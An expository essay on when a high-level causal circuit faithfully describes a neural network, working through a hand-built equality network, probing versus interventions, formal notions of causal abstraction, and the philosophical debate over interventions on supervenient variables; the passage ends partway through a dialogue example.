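# When a high-level causal description of a neural network is legitimate

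## Causal models, neural networks and the question

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through long chains of simple arithmetic. Its designers choose the layout, but a training procedure sets the numbers (the weights) that determine what the arithmetic does. The weights come without labels explaining their roles. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies a trained network's internals to work out how it arrives at its outputs. Its explanations are often small diagrams of steps a person can follow, such as checking two conditions and combining the results. Causal abstraction is the theory of when such a diagram is a faithful simplification of a system with many more parts. Researchers have applied it to weather patterns, human brains, batteries and epidemics as well as to neural networks (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025, *Causal Abstraction*).

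### Causal models and interventions

A causal model consists of variables and rules. Each variable has a set of possible values, and each has one rule that computes its value from the values of other variables, its parents. A variable without parents gets its value from outside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
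- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The knob runs from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the other outside variables are 0 or 1. If the gas is connected, the knob is at 3, the igniter is pressed and the meat is on, the rules give a gas level of 3, a flame of 3 and well-done meat. As long as no variable depends on itself through a loop, the outside variables determine all the others, which can be calculated in order.

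An intervention overrides one variable's rule, usually by fixing its value, and leaves the other rules unchanged. Fixing the flame at 1 replaces the second rule with Flame = 1. The meat now comes out rare, because the third rule still applies. The gas level stays at 3, because no rule in the model makes the gas depend on the flame.

Someone who sees the flame at 1 on the working grill can infer that the knob is on low, but someone who has set the flame to 1 by other means can infer nothing about the knob. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* illustrates this difference with the stock example of a barometer. Air pressure drops, the column of mercury falls, and a storm follows shortly afterwards. The falling mercury is good evidence of a storm, but pushing the mercury down by hand will not cause one.

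Pearl (2009) points out in *Causal inference in statistics* that a doctor cannot learn from the statistics of symptoms and diseases alone whether curing the symptoms would cure the disease. Pearl writes an intervention as do(x), which means replacing the function that normally determines X with the constant x and keeping the rest of the model unchanged. Interventions are often expensive or impossible in medicine and economics, and much of the literature is therefore about estimating their effects from observations. Researchers can carry out these interventions directly on a neural network.

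### Same or different, twice over

The running example is the hierarchical equality task. The input is two pairs of objects, and the task is to decide whether the relation in the first pair (same or different) matches the relation in the second. The answer is yes for two triangles followed by two squares, since the objects within each pair are the same. The answer is also yes for a triangle and a square followed by a circle and a star, since the objects within each pair are different. The answer is no for a triangle and a square followed by two circles.

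Premack introduced a version of the task in 1983 as a test of abstract thought. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025), humans and chimpanzees succeed at it, while pigeons and some other species have not shown success. Some researchers concluded that the task requires a symbolic architecture and that neural networks would fail to generalize on it. However, networks learn it well, which raises the question of how they do it.

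The natural guess is the procedure a person would write down. In its simplest form each object is just a 0 or a 1, the inputs are A1 to A4, and three gates do the work:

- B1 = 1 if A1 equals A2, otherwise 0 ("first pair same")
- B2 = 1 if A3 equals A4, otherwise 0 ("second pair same")
- C = 1 if B1 equals B2, otherwise 0 ("the relations match")

Suppose the input is 1, 1, 1, 0. The first pair is the same, so B1 = 1. The second pair differs, so B2 = 0. Because B1 and B2 differ, C = 0. If we keep the input but intervene to set B2 to 1, B1 is still 1, so the last gate compares 1 with 1 and C becomes 1. Observing B2 = 1 in an ordinary run would show that A3 and A4 are equal, but after this intervention they are still 1 and 0.

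### A network is a causal model too

A feedforward network arranges its variables, the neurons, in layers. A neuron multiplies each value in the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The value a neuron takes on a given input is its activation.

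A feedforward network is a causal model in exactly the sense above, with one variable per neuron, because it has no loops and the rule for computing each neuron is known. The Stanford AI Lab has pointed out that it is odd for a network to be a closed, deterministic system whose causal relations are all known, when tracing its arithmetic still does not answer the questions people have about it, such as whether it is safe to deploy.

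Geiger, Harding and Icard built a small network by hand for the equality task, and it is small enough to check on paper. It has four inputs, X1 to X4, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output, Y. The first hidden layer is:

- H1 = ReLU(X1 − X2) and H2 = ReLU(X2 − X1)
- H3 = ReLU(X3 − X4) and H4 = ReLU(X4 − X3)

H1 + H2 is therefore the size of the difference within the first pair; call it d1. H3 + H4 is the size of the difference within the second pair, d2. The second hidden layer computes ReLU(d1 − d2), ReLU(d2 − d1), d1 and d2, and the output neuron combines them:

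Y = ReLU( |d1 − d2| − 0.99 × (d1 + d2) )

(The paper prints the 0.99s without minus signs, but the network gives the right answers only with them.) An output of 0 means the relations match, and any output above 0 means they do not. On the input 1, 1, 1, 0, the first hidden layer is 0, 0, 1, 0, so d1 = 0, d2 = 1 and Y = 0.01, which correctly means no match.

That list of four activations, (0, 0, 1, 0), is a vector, a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A direction in this space is a set of weights, one for each neuron, and reading the vector along a direction means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. Reading along the direction (0, 0, 1, 1) gives H3 + H4, which is 0 when the two objects in the second pair are the same and 1 when they differ. Neither activation alone is enough to distinguish these cases. H3, for example, is 0 when the objects are equal,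 but also when X4 is the larger. A subspace is everything that can be reached by combining a few directions, such as the plane spanned by the H3 and H4 axes.

In trained networks, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers have largely turned from neurons to directions and subspaces. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a direction in activation space can represent a concept, so the activation along it measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding or subtracting the direction changes the network's behavior accordingly. The strong version of the hypothesis applies this to all concepts, and the weak version only to some. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds support for the weak version, and enough counterexamples to call the hypothesis a useful approximation rather than a universal law.

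### What the question is

The circuit and the network are two causal models of the same task. The circuit is the high-level model, with a few variables that people understand, and the network is the low-level model, with a variable for every neuron.

In the hand-built network, the obvious counterpart to fixing B2 at 1 is setting both H3 and H4 to 0, the values they take whenever the second pair is the same. On the input 1, 1, 1, 0, this lowers Y from 0.01 to 0, so the answer flips to "match", just as C flipped in the circuit.

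Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, trained a three-layer ReLU network on the task, with a random vector standing for each object. In the version that *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) describes, each object is four numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, and the four objects joined end to end make an input of 16 numbers. The trained network answered perfectly, even on vectors that were not in its training data. But nobody assigned any neurons to B2, and inspecting the weights gives no indication of whether the network follows the circuit.

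The first part of the question is when fixing B2 corresponds to something one can do to the neurons. The second is whether such a correspondence makes the circuit a true description of how the network works. Finding a correspondence does not by itself show that the description is true, since the correspondence might be a product of how hard someone looked for it.

### Outputs, decodable information and causal role

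Three claims about the network and the circuit are easy to confuse: that the network gives the circuit's outputs, that a researcher can read the value of B2 off the network's activations, and that the network uses that value to compute its answer. They need different evidence, and only the last is about how the network works.

Matching outputs is the weakest of them. When objects can only be 0 or 1, the circuit's output depends only on whether the number of 1s in the input is even. A rival circuit that compares the first object with the third and the second with the fourth, then checks whether those two results agree, gives the same answer on all 16 possible inputs, yet it has no variable for "second pair same". With more kinds of object, that rival fails (for example, on a triangle, a square and two circles), but others still give the right answers. Geiger, Wu and colleagues considered one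 model that computes only whether the first pair is the same and leaves the rest to the final step, and another whose single intermediate variable stores which object came first. Both solve the task perfectly, so a perfect test score cannot distinguish between these models.

Reading B2 off the activations gives evidence from inside the network, but it doesn't show that the network uses B2. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a layer's activations. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare a successful probe to someone who throws block letters into a pond and works out the word from the ripples, which carry the information even though the pond does nothing with it.

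The hand-built network shows how this can happen. Suppose we add copies of H3 and H4 to the first hidden layer, with outgoing weights of zero. A probe on the copies can decode B2 without error, but intervening on them cannot change the output. A powerful enough probe could even compute B2 from the raw input, before the network has processed it.

Real networks show the same gap. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) examined where a language model starts to act on a conversation partner's inferred expertise. A probe decoded expertise most easily at layer 8, but intervening on it there did nothing. Interventions began to work only near layer 36. The study used one model and 28 synthetic base conversations, so these layer numbers may not be typical.

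Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model from Google. They broke the model's activations into thousands of learned directions, or features, and ranked these both by how closely they align with the probe and by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer is to them. Twelve features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing shared features flipped the answer on 13 to 27 percent of statements, depending on how many were removed, compared with 6 percent for features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe and 1 percent for random features. The shared features were chosen partly for their influence on the answer, so some effect was expected. The low figure for the features aligned only with the probe is more informative, although on held-out data the gap narrowed to about 12 percent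 for shared features and 8.5 percent for those aligned only with the probe.

The mismatch can also go the other way. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image network to count black shapes and then copied activations from one image's run into another's. In the last layers, a probe could read the count with over 90 percent accuracy from the patches containing objects, yet replacing those patches did not change the answer. In the middle layers the probe did much worse, but replacing a shape's activations in a one-shape image with the same shape's activations from a two-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2. The effect was crude, since a three-shape source also raised the answer only to 2. The probe's weak performance shows only that this kind of probe did not find the information, which may still be present.

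A claim about causal role needs evidence from interventions, but a change in the output is not enough, because damage to almost any active part of a network will change some answers. If the network computes through B2, then putting the network into the state that stands for "second pair same" must produce the same answer that the circuit gives with B2 fixed at 1, whatever the input. The standard test is the interchange intervention, which copies activations from one run into another, as Huang and Chang did.

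Philosophers of representation ask for something similar. On the criteria that Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt, a part of a system represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for the task, and the part can misrepresent the property. The hand-built network meets the last condition in the intervention above. With H3 and H4 held at 0 on the input 1, 1, 1, 0, it treats two different objects as the same and gives the wrong answer that would follow from that mistake.

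## Matching interventions on neurons to interventions on a high-level variable

In the hand-built network, setting H3 and H4 to 0 has the same effect as setting B2 to 1. Some high-level variables have no matching low-level intervention, because the value being set corresponds to several low-level states that behave differently. The standard example comes from medicine.

### Total cholesterol

Doctors once treated the total amount of cholesterol in the blood as an important cause of heart disease. When researchers tested the idea by putting patients on diets that raised or lowered the total, higher total cholesterol led to less heart disease in some experiments and more in others. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, take this example from Spirtes and Scheines (2004) and trace the conflicting results to the choice of variable.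 In their simplified model, total cholesterol is the sum of low-density lipoprotein (LDL), which promotes heart disease, and high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which protects against it. A diet that raises LDL and a diet that raises HDL both raise the total, but they have opposite effects on heart disease.

Suppose someone proposes to set a patient's total cholesterol to 200. They could do this with an LDL of 130 and an HDL of 70, or with an LDL of 160 and an HDL of 40. If risk were LDL minus HDL (a rule invented for illustration), it would be 60 in the first case and 120 in the second. So setting total cholesterol to 200 has no single effect on risk. One could average the effect over the diets people actually follow, but the average would change whenever the diets did.

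The two blood states are realizers of the value 200. For an intervention on a high-level variable to have a definite effect, all realizers of the value must have the same effect on the other high-level variables. They can differ in any other way. Total cholesterol would pass if LDL and HDL did equal harm, because risk would then depend only on their sum. It would also pass in a model whose only other variable was the reading of a laboratory test for total cholesterol. Whether a variable is acceptable therefore depends on the other variables in the model. (Philosophers have long argued over what follows from one state having many realizers; here it is only a constraint on interventions.)

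### The consistency condition

Rubenstein and colleagues turned this lesson into a definition, which they call an exact transformation. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues give a version for models without randomness, such as neural networks:

τ(Run(L under i)) = Run(H under ω(i))

L is the low-level model, here the network, H is the high-level model, here the circuit, and i is an intervention on L. Run computes the value of every variable in order, so Run(L under i) is the complete list of the network's activations under that intervention. The state map τ translates that list into values of the high-level variables. On the right-hand side, the intervention map ω translates i into an intervention on the circuit, and Run computes the values of the circuit's variables under it. The equation must hold for every i that ω translates.

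An intervention on neurons thus leads to a high-level state by two routes, and both must give the same state. Setting H3 and H4 to 0 on the input 1, 1, 1, 0, as before, gives B1 = 1, B2 = 1, C = 1 by both routes. (Feeding in an input also counts as an intervention, since it fixes X1 to X4.) Because the whole high-level state must match, this condition is stricter than requiring only the same output.

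The equation has no solution when the high-level variable is total cholesterol. One diet produces 130 and 70 and the other produces 160 and 40, so ω must send both to "total = 200". Whatever rule the high-level model uses for heart disease, the right-hand side then has the same risk value for both diets, but the left-hand side is 60 for one and 120 for the other.

Both maps can be partial, meaning they need not be defined for every state or every intervention. Setting H3 to −5, for instance, puts the network in a state that corresponds to no state of the circuit. But both maps must be surjective, meaning every high-level state and every high-level intervention under consideration must have at least one low-level counterpart. Otherwise the high-level model could describe the effects of interventions that nobody could carry out on the network. In Rubenstein and colleagues' original version,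 the models include chance, and the two sides of the equation are probability distributions instead of single states.

### Keeping interventions in order

Exact transformation also requires that if an intervention j extends an intervention i, then ω(j) extends ω(i). One intervention extends another if it fixes everything the other fixes, at the same values, and possibly more. For example, setting all of H1 to H4 extends setting only H3 and H4, provided H3 and H4 take the same values in both, and every intervention extends doing nothing. The intervention map ω must preserve this order.

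Rubenstein and colleagues use a model of three variables, in which X3 is X1 + X2 plus noise, to show what goes wrong when low-level and high-level interventions don't match. The high-level model keeps only X3 and the sum S = X1 + X2.

Suppose first that X2 always happens to equal −X1, so S is always 0 without intervention. Setting X2 to 0 gives S the same distribution as X1. Now take a high-level model in which S has that distribution without intervention. We can satisfy the consistency equation by pairing the low-level system without intervention with the high-level intervention "set S to 0", and pairing the low-level intervention "set X2 to 0" with the high-level system without intervention. All the distributions agree, but the high-level model represents the absence of a low-level intervention as an intervention.

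We could forbid this by requiring that doing nothing at the low level always corresponds to doing nothing at the high level, but that isn't enough. Suppose X1 is always 1 and X2 varies. Setting X2 to 0 makes the sum S equal 1, so we pair it with "set S to 1". Setting X1 to 0 as well makes S equal 0, so we pair the combination with "set S to 0". The second low-level step only adds to the first, but S cannot be held at 1 and 0 at the same time, so anyone planning the two steps with the high-level model would wrongly conclude that they have to undo the first before taking the second.

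The equality circuit depends on this kind of combination because its last gate compares B1 with B2, and to check that gate a researcher must be able to fix B1 and then also fix B2.

### Loopholes in exact transformation

Exact transformation is a weak condition, even with the order requirement. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) showed that unrelated models can satisfy it and tightened the definition in several steps.

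Beckers and Halpern first showed that a convenient choice of probabilities can make any two models exact transformations of each other. Suppose one model describes a gas grill and the other the weather. Each has a single set of outside conditions that occurs with certainty, and the only intervention allowed is to do nothing. Each model then has only one possible state, and mapping every state of one model to the other's one possible state satisfies the equation. Beckers and Halpern therefore require the match to hold for every probability distribution over the low-level conditions, and call the result a uniform transformation. They prove that this is equivalent to matching the models condition by condition, with a function that translates each set of low-level outside conditions into a high-level one. When there are few conditions and few interventions, matching puts few constraints on the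 high-level model. A similar problem arises when someone has checked a circuit on only a handful of inputs.

The modeler still chooses ω in a uniform transformation, and that choice can hide a difference in causal structure. Suppose X2 copies X1 in one model, while X1 and X2 are independent in another. We allow only interventions on X1 in the copying model, and only interventions that set both variables to the same value in the independent model. The state map leaves all values unchanged, and ω pairs "set X1 to 0" with "set X1 and X2 to 0" (and likewise for 1). Both models end up in the same state under every pair of interventions, so each is a uniform transformation of the other, although X1 causes X2 only in the copying model.

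Beckers and Halpern fix this by deriving ω from τ. For a given low-level intervention, they take every low-level state compatible with it and translate each one with τ. If the resulting set is exactly the set of high-level states in which certain variables have certain values, then the high-level counterpart is to fix those variables at those values. Otherwise, the intervention has no counterpart. When τ leaves all values as they are, "set X1 to 0" can correspond only to "set X1 to 0", so the trick no longer works.

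A high-level model could also contain more than the low-level one. For example, we can add to any model a variable X* that influences all the others, so that they work as before when X* is 1 and behave arbitrarily when X* is 0. If the state map τ always gives X* = 1, the larger model is a uniform transformation of the smaller, even though its behavior at X* = 0 corresponds to nothing in the smaller model. Requiring τ to be surjective rules this out, and the version by Geiger and colleagues above already requires it. Beckers and Halpern call a match with a derived ω and a surjective τ a τ-abstraction.

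The modeler can still choose which interventions to allow, and could drop every one for which the equation fails. Strong abstraction removes this choice. It requires every high-level intervention to have a low-level counterpart, and the equation to hold for every low-level intervention that the derived map translates into a high-level one.

Requiring every high-level intervention to have a low-level counterpart is sometimes too strict, as Beckers and Halpern acknowledge. In one of their examples, the low level is a grid of 100 by 100 black or white pixels, and the high level records how many pixels are black in the upper half and how many in the left half. The two halves share 2,500 pixels, so if all 5,000 pixels in the upper half are black, the left half must have at least 2,500 black ones. Because setting one count can restrict the other, some high-level interventions have no low-level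 counterpart, even though there is nothing wrong with the high-level description.

In another example, the low-level variables are an object's velocity, height and mass, and the high-level variables are its kinetic and potential energy. Suppose we set the mass to 2 kilograms. Every combination of the two energies is still possible, given a suitable velocity and height, so the derived map takes this intervention to no intervention on the energies. But changing the mass of a moving object changes its energy, so the equation fails. Beckers and Halpern recover a sensible τ-abstraction by allowing only interventions that set velocity, height and mass together.

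### A separate group for each variable

Beckers and Halpern's strictest notion of abstraction is constructive abstraction. It is a strong abstraction in which the low-level variables divide into non-overlapping groups, one for each high-level variable, plus a group of leftovers that the high-level description ignores. The value of each high-level variable depends only on its own group. They expected this to be the most common form in practice.

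They illustrate grouping with a referendum in which 99 people vote and the campaign can run two advertisements. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and people in the same group respond to the advertisements alike. The high-level model records the number of yes votes in each group and who won. Setting a group's count to 20 means fixing all 33 of its votes so that exactly 20 are yes. About 573 million combinations of votes do this, and they all have the same effect on the result because only the total matters. But making one particular voter say yes has no obvious high-level counterpart.

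Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, apart from some minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive. Englberger and Dhami (2025) disagree in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, arguing that concepts can be stored in ways that no grouping of neurons can separate. For example, two concepts may lie along perpendicular directions that are tilted relative to the axes of two neurons, so that each concept depends on both neurons. However, this case needs a broader notion of intervention than Beckers and Halpern's, because fixing one of the two neurons sets neither concept. Researchers who study trained networks usually handle this case with an alignment map, an invertible change of coordinates applied before forming the groups.

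In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues prove that any such grouping can be broken down into three operations: dropping the leftover variables, merging each group into one variable with several components, and merging values. The cholesterol problem comes from the third operation. Replacing LDL and HDL with a single two-part variable loses no information, because (130, 70) and (160, 40) are still different values. Merging values then turns both into a total of 200, which removes the distinction between them.

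### The equality network in numbers

In the hand-built network, H1 and H2 form the group for B1, H3 and H4 form the group for B2, and Y alone forms the group for C. Each of the circuit's inputs corresponds to one input neuron. The four neurons in the second hidden layer belong to no group.

When each object is 0 or 1, H1 and H2 have three possible joint states. Equal objects give (0, 0), the input 1, 0 gives (1, 0), and the input 0, 1 gives (0, 1). The state map sends (0, 0) to "first pair same" and both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to "first pair different". So two joint states realize the value "different", and they also encode which object is the 1.

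The circuit needs these two realizers to have the same effect, and they do. H1 and H2 have identical outgoing weights, so everything after them depends only on their sum d1, the size of the difference in the first pair. Which object is the 1 makes no difference from there on. The same holds for H3, H4 and their sum d2. That leaves four cases, in which the total before the last ReLU is the distance between d1 and d2, minus 0.99 × (d1 + d2):

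| First pair | Second pair | d1 | d2 | Total before the last ReLU | Y | C in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | 1 (match) |
| different | same | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 (no match) |
| same | different | 0 | 1 | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 (no match) |
| different | different | 1 | 1 | 0 − 1.98 = −1.98 | 0 | 1 (match) |

An output of 0 means "match", so the network and the circuit agree in every row. The rows also cover the interventions, because Y depends only on d1 and d2, which are 0 or 1 under every combination of input and intervention. There are 16 × 4 × 4 = 256 such combinations, since for each of the 16 inputs we can leave H1 and H2 alone or put them in any of their three states, and do the same with H3 and H4.

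For example, the input 1, 0, 0, 0 puts H1 and H2 in the state (1, 0), and Y is 0.01. If we overwrite that state with (0, 1), both activations change but Y does not, as the circuit predicts when we set B1 to the value it already has. If we overwrite it with (0, 0), Y drops to 0, as the circuit predicts when we change B1 to "same".

Fixing only one neuron of a group causes the same difficulty as fixing the mass of the moving object. With H1 fixed at 0, B1 can still take either value, depending on H2, so Beckers and Halpern's derived map would translate the intervention into no intervention at all. But on an input that starts with 1, 0, the intervention changes (H1, H2) from (1, 0) to (0, 0) and flips B1. Geiger and colleagues avoid the problem by defining ω only for interventions that fix whole groups.

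No input can produce the state (1, 1), since H1 is positive only when X1 is the larger and H2 only when X2 is, but a researcher can still write it into the network. Geiger and colleagues describe the state map for B1 as a check of whether H1 and H2 are equal, which would classify (1, 1) as "same", but the network treats it as "different". With (1, 1) for the first pair and two equal objects in the second, d1 is 2 and d2 is 0, so Y = 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which means no match. Their map is therefore correct only if it is undefined at (1, 1). Their definition allows this, since it uses partial maps and concerns states that actual inputs produce. Beckers and Halpern require a map that is defined on every state of the group.

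### Translating from the high level down

*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) makes the distinction between all states and reachable states explicit. It restates the theory in category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies processes through how they combine. In this framework, a notion of abstraction depends on which questions one can ask about the models, such as "what happens under this intervention?", and on the direction in which one translates them.

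In the definitions so far, ω maps an intervention on neurons, such as "set H1 to 1 and H2 to 0", to its high-level counterpart, "set B1 to 0". Several low-level interventions can have the same counterpart. Exact transformation, which Lorenz and Tull call perhaps the weakest notion in the literature, uses ω in this direction.

Lorenz and Tull argue that constructive abstraction is fundamentally a downward translation. It turns "intervene on B1" into "intervene on H1 and H2", leaving the values open in both. The state map τ still runs upward. For any values set in H1 and H2, τ gives the corresponding value of B1, and the two models must then agree. They prove that constructive abstraction is equivalent to such a translation, and that the upward map follows from it once the values are filled in.

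The change of direction matters because a downward map assigns B1 to the same neurons whatever its value. Exact transformation alone does not require this, so it allows "set B1 to 1" to correspond to an intervention on one set of neurons and "set B1 to 0" to an intervention on a different set. Such a pairing might satisfy every equation, but it would be odd to conclude that some part of the network stores B1.

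Lorenz and Tull also define interchange abstraction, which applies the constructive condition only to states that the model reaches on its own inputs. Different groups can take their states from different inputs, so (1, 0) for the first pair may come from one run and (0, 1) for the second pair from another. In the hand-built network, the restriction allows (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) but excludes (1, 1). The restriction is useful because it may not be possible to check the constructive condition on arbitrary states. Under an interchange abstraction, the condition may still fail on states that no input produces.

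Their framework also leads to a condition on single mechanisms that is stricter than constructive abstraction. The models must agree under interventions, and each rule of the high-level model must also correspond to its own arrangement of low-level parts. Englberger and Dhami's definition, once corrected, is the same condition. In the hand-built network, natural candidates for these parts are H1 and H2 for the first gate, H3 and H4 for the second, and the remaining layers for the last. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often abstractions of practical interest satisfy the condition.

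### Larger numbers

The check of the hand-built network covered inputs of 0 and 1, but its neurons accept any number. Take the input 200, 0, 1, 0. Both pairs consist of different objects, so the relations match and the correct output is 0. The differences are d1 = 200 and d2 = 1, which gives

Y = 199 − 0.99 × 201 = 199 − 198.99 = 0.01

The network's answer is that the relations differ. No intervention is needed to produce the error, and the weights are the same as before.

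To find where the network starts to fail, let d1 be the larger difference and d2 the smaller. The output is 0 exactly when d1 − d2 is at most 0.99 × (d1 + d2), which simplifies to d1 ≤ 199 × d2. So for arbitrary numbers, the network computes whether the larger difference is at most 199 times the smaller one, not whether the two relations match. With inputs of 0 and 1, the two tests always give the same answer, because the differences are either equal or one of them is 0.

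The cholesterol problem arises here too. When the second pair differs by 1, the network outputs "match" if the first pair differs by 100 and "no match" if it differs by 200, although both differences are realizers of "first pair different". A different state map on the same groups of neurons would not help. Suppose we could sort the differences in each pair into two classes so that the network's output was "match" exactly when the classes agreed. The network outputs "match" for a first-pair difference of 1 and a second-pair difference of 100, for 10,000 and 100, and for 1 and 1, so all four of these differences would be in the same class. The output for 10,000 and 1 would then have to be "match", but it is "no match" because 10,000 is more than 199 times 1.

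The claim that the circuit is a constructive abstraction of this network must therefore specify an input domain, the set of inputs for which the description is supposed to hold. The claim is true for inputs of 0 and 1 but false for arbitrary numbers. Changing the 0.99 doesn't make it true for all numbers. With 0.999 the network still fails when the ratio exceeds 1,999, and with 1 it would give "match" for every input, because the distance between d1 and d2 is never greater than their sum.

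## What counts as an intervention on a high-level variable

In the hand-built network, B2 summarizes the state of neurons H3 and H4, so it cannot change unless their state does. Philosophers call this relation supervenience, and they would call H3 and H4 the base of B2. Their usual example is a decision, which supervenes on a state of the brain. The intervention map ω pairs "set H3 and H4 to 0" with "set B2 to 1". But on the most influential philosophical definition of an intervention, it is doubtful that setting H3 and H4 to 0 counts as an intervention on B2.

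### Reaching the effect only through the target

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) defines causes in terms of interventions, an approach that philosophers call interventionism. X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if some possible intervention on X would change Y (or the probabilities of its values) while all the other variables in the set stay fixed. An intervention on X with respect to Y must meet four conditions:

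- It causes X to take some value.
- It overrides the other causes of X.
- It affects Y only along routes that pass through X.
- It is statistically independent of any cause of Y that acts along a route bypassing X.

The last two conditions exclude confounders, other causes that could explain the change in Y. Suppose someone tests whether falling mercury causes storms by lowering the air pressure, which lowers the mercury. The pressure might cause a storm directly, so this is not an intervention on the mercury. Pushing the mercury down by hand doesn't qualify either if the person does it only on days when the pressure is already falling.

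Suppose we set H3 and H4 to 0. The path from this intervention to Y runs from these neurons into the second hidden layer. If B2 is a variable distinct from the two neurons, the path bypasses B2.

### The exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim had raised a similar difficulty about the mind without relying on interventions. Baumgartner summarizes the argument in *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism*. Suppose a brain state P is sufficient for a movement, and a decision M supervenes on P but is not identical to it. Then either the movement has two sufficient causes or M does not cause it. Events rarely have two sufficient causes, and when they do, as when two bullets strike at the same moment, the causes act along independent routes. M and P are not independent, so Kim concludes that M does not cause the movement. Anyone who disagrees must explain how M can,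 in Kim's words, "ride piggyback on physical causal chains".

The argument carries over to the network. The neurons' activations determine Y completely, which seems to leave nothing for B2 to cause.

Several philosophers hoped that interventionism would answer Kim. If changing people's decisions changes their movements, then decisions cause movements, and an experiment can show it. Baumgartner argues that Woodward's definition in fact rules this out:

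1. M supervenes on P, differs from P, and neither causes the other.
2. P causes the movement, so it does so along a route that bypasses M.
3. An intervention on M with respect to the movement must therefore be independent of P.
4. Every change in M comes with a change in P, so no such intervention is possible, and M does not cause the movement.

This version needs weaker premises than Kim's. It requires only that P influence the movement, not that P be sufficient for it, and it doesn't assume that double causes are rare. Interventionism allows an effect to have two sufficient causes if someone could vary each while holding the other fixed, but nobody can do that with M and P.

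Leaving P out of the model doesn't help, because Woodward's conditions on interventions cover all causes of the effect, including those the model omits. Baumgartner's *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible* considers restricting the conditions to causes within the model, and shows that the relaxed definition would count mere correlations as causal. For example, if the model omitted air pressure, someone who pushed a barometer's mercury down on days of falling pressure would count, by this definition, as having shown that the mercury level causes storms.

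### Woodward's amendment

Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies that exclusion arguments are wrong about what an experimenter should hold fixed. In Baumgartner's reconstruction of the amended definition, an intervention on X may also affect Y through variables related to X by supervenience or definition, which the experimenter need not hold fixed. All other causes of Y remain potential confounders. Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, adds that an intervention on a high-level variable simultaneously changes its realizer to fit the new high-level value.

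One of Woodward's arguments is again total cholesterol. Nobody would test its effect by changing the total while holding LDL and HDL fixed, since that is arithmetically impossible. Nor does a researcher testing a drug try to vary the drug while holding its chemistry fixed. (Yablo, and List and Menzies, approach exclusion differently, by asking which description of a cause is proportional to its effect.)

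Under the amended definition, writing 0 to H3 and H4 is an intervention on B2. But raising LDL and raising HDL also both count as interventions on total cholesterol, despite their opposite effects. So the amendment makes it possible to intervene on a high-level variable, but the intervention has a single effect only if all realizers of a value have the same effect.

### What critics say the amendment concedes

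Baumgartner objects that Woodward's examples are too easy. Total cholesterol is just the sum of LDL and HDL, so it has no effects of its own that the two could confound. But the philosophers who turned to interventionism for help believe that mental properties don't reduce to brain states the way total cholesterol reduces to LDL and HDL. If they are right, it is unclear why a brain state couldn't confound an experiment on a decision, as any other cause could.

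His other objection concerns evidence. Suppose two causal diagrams are identical except that one has an arrow from the decision to an effect of the brain state. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to change the decision while holding the brain state fixed, which supervenience makes impossible. No experiment can therefore favor either diagram, yet the amended definition always selects the one with the arrow. Baumgartner concludes that this preference is either an undefended metaphysical assumption or a convention about drawing diagrams. A convention of using as few arrows as possible would select the other diagram. Woodward answers that the two diagrams represent the same causal structure, because under interventionism causal structures differ only if they differ in what interventions can do.

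Baetu, in *How interventionist accounts of causation work in experimental practice*, argues that the amendment undermines experiments because it permits "fat-handed" interventions, which change several variables at once and so cannot show which one was responsible. Baetu prefers to compare two systems that are alike except for the manipulated variable, as biomedical researchers do with treatment and control groups. The experimenter then does not have to assume in advance which background variables are causes and which are supervenience bases. If it remains unclear whether the manipulation changed one variable or several, only more information about the system can settle it.

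Both criticisms seem less serious for neural networks than for minds. A researcher defines B2 through the state map, much as a doctor defines total cholesterol as a sum, so we know how B2 relates to H3 and H4. But for the same reason, "B2 causes C" only describes a pattern in the neurons' effects, not an additional cause in the network.

Baetu's worry still applies in another form, because the neurons that carry B2 may carry other information too. In the hand-built network with inputs of 0 and 1, they also carry information about which object is larger. This is harmless there, but in a trained network such information might affect the output.

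### The action that did not count

*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) uses a dialogue to introduce the problem of telling whether an action was an intervention on the intended variable. Omar has measured two correlated quantities, A and B. Both average 0, and A has a variance of 1 while B has a variance of 2. Omar is sure that no hidden factor influences both. Sofia is sure that A causes B, and she suggests testing this by having Omar set B to 5. If she is right, A should vary just as before.

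Omar's first attempt leaves B varying around 0, so it didn't set B to 5. His second attempt fixes B at 5 but also fixes A at 1. Sofia says this doesn't count as do(B=5) because Omar has also intervened on A. His third attempt fixes B at 5 and leaves A varying as before. Sofia says her prediction was correct.

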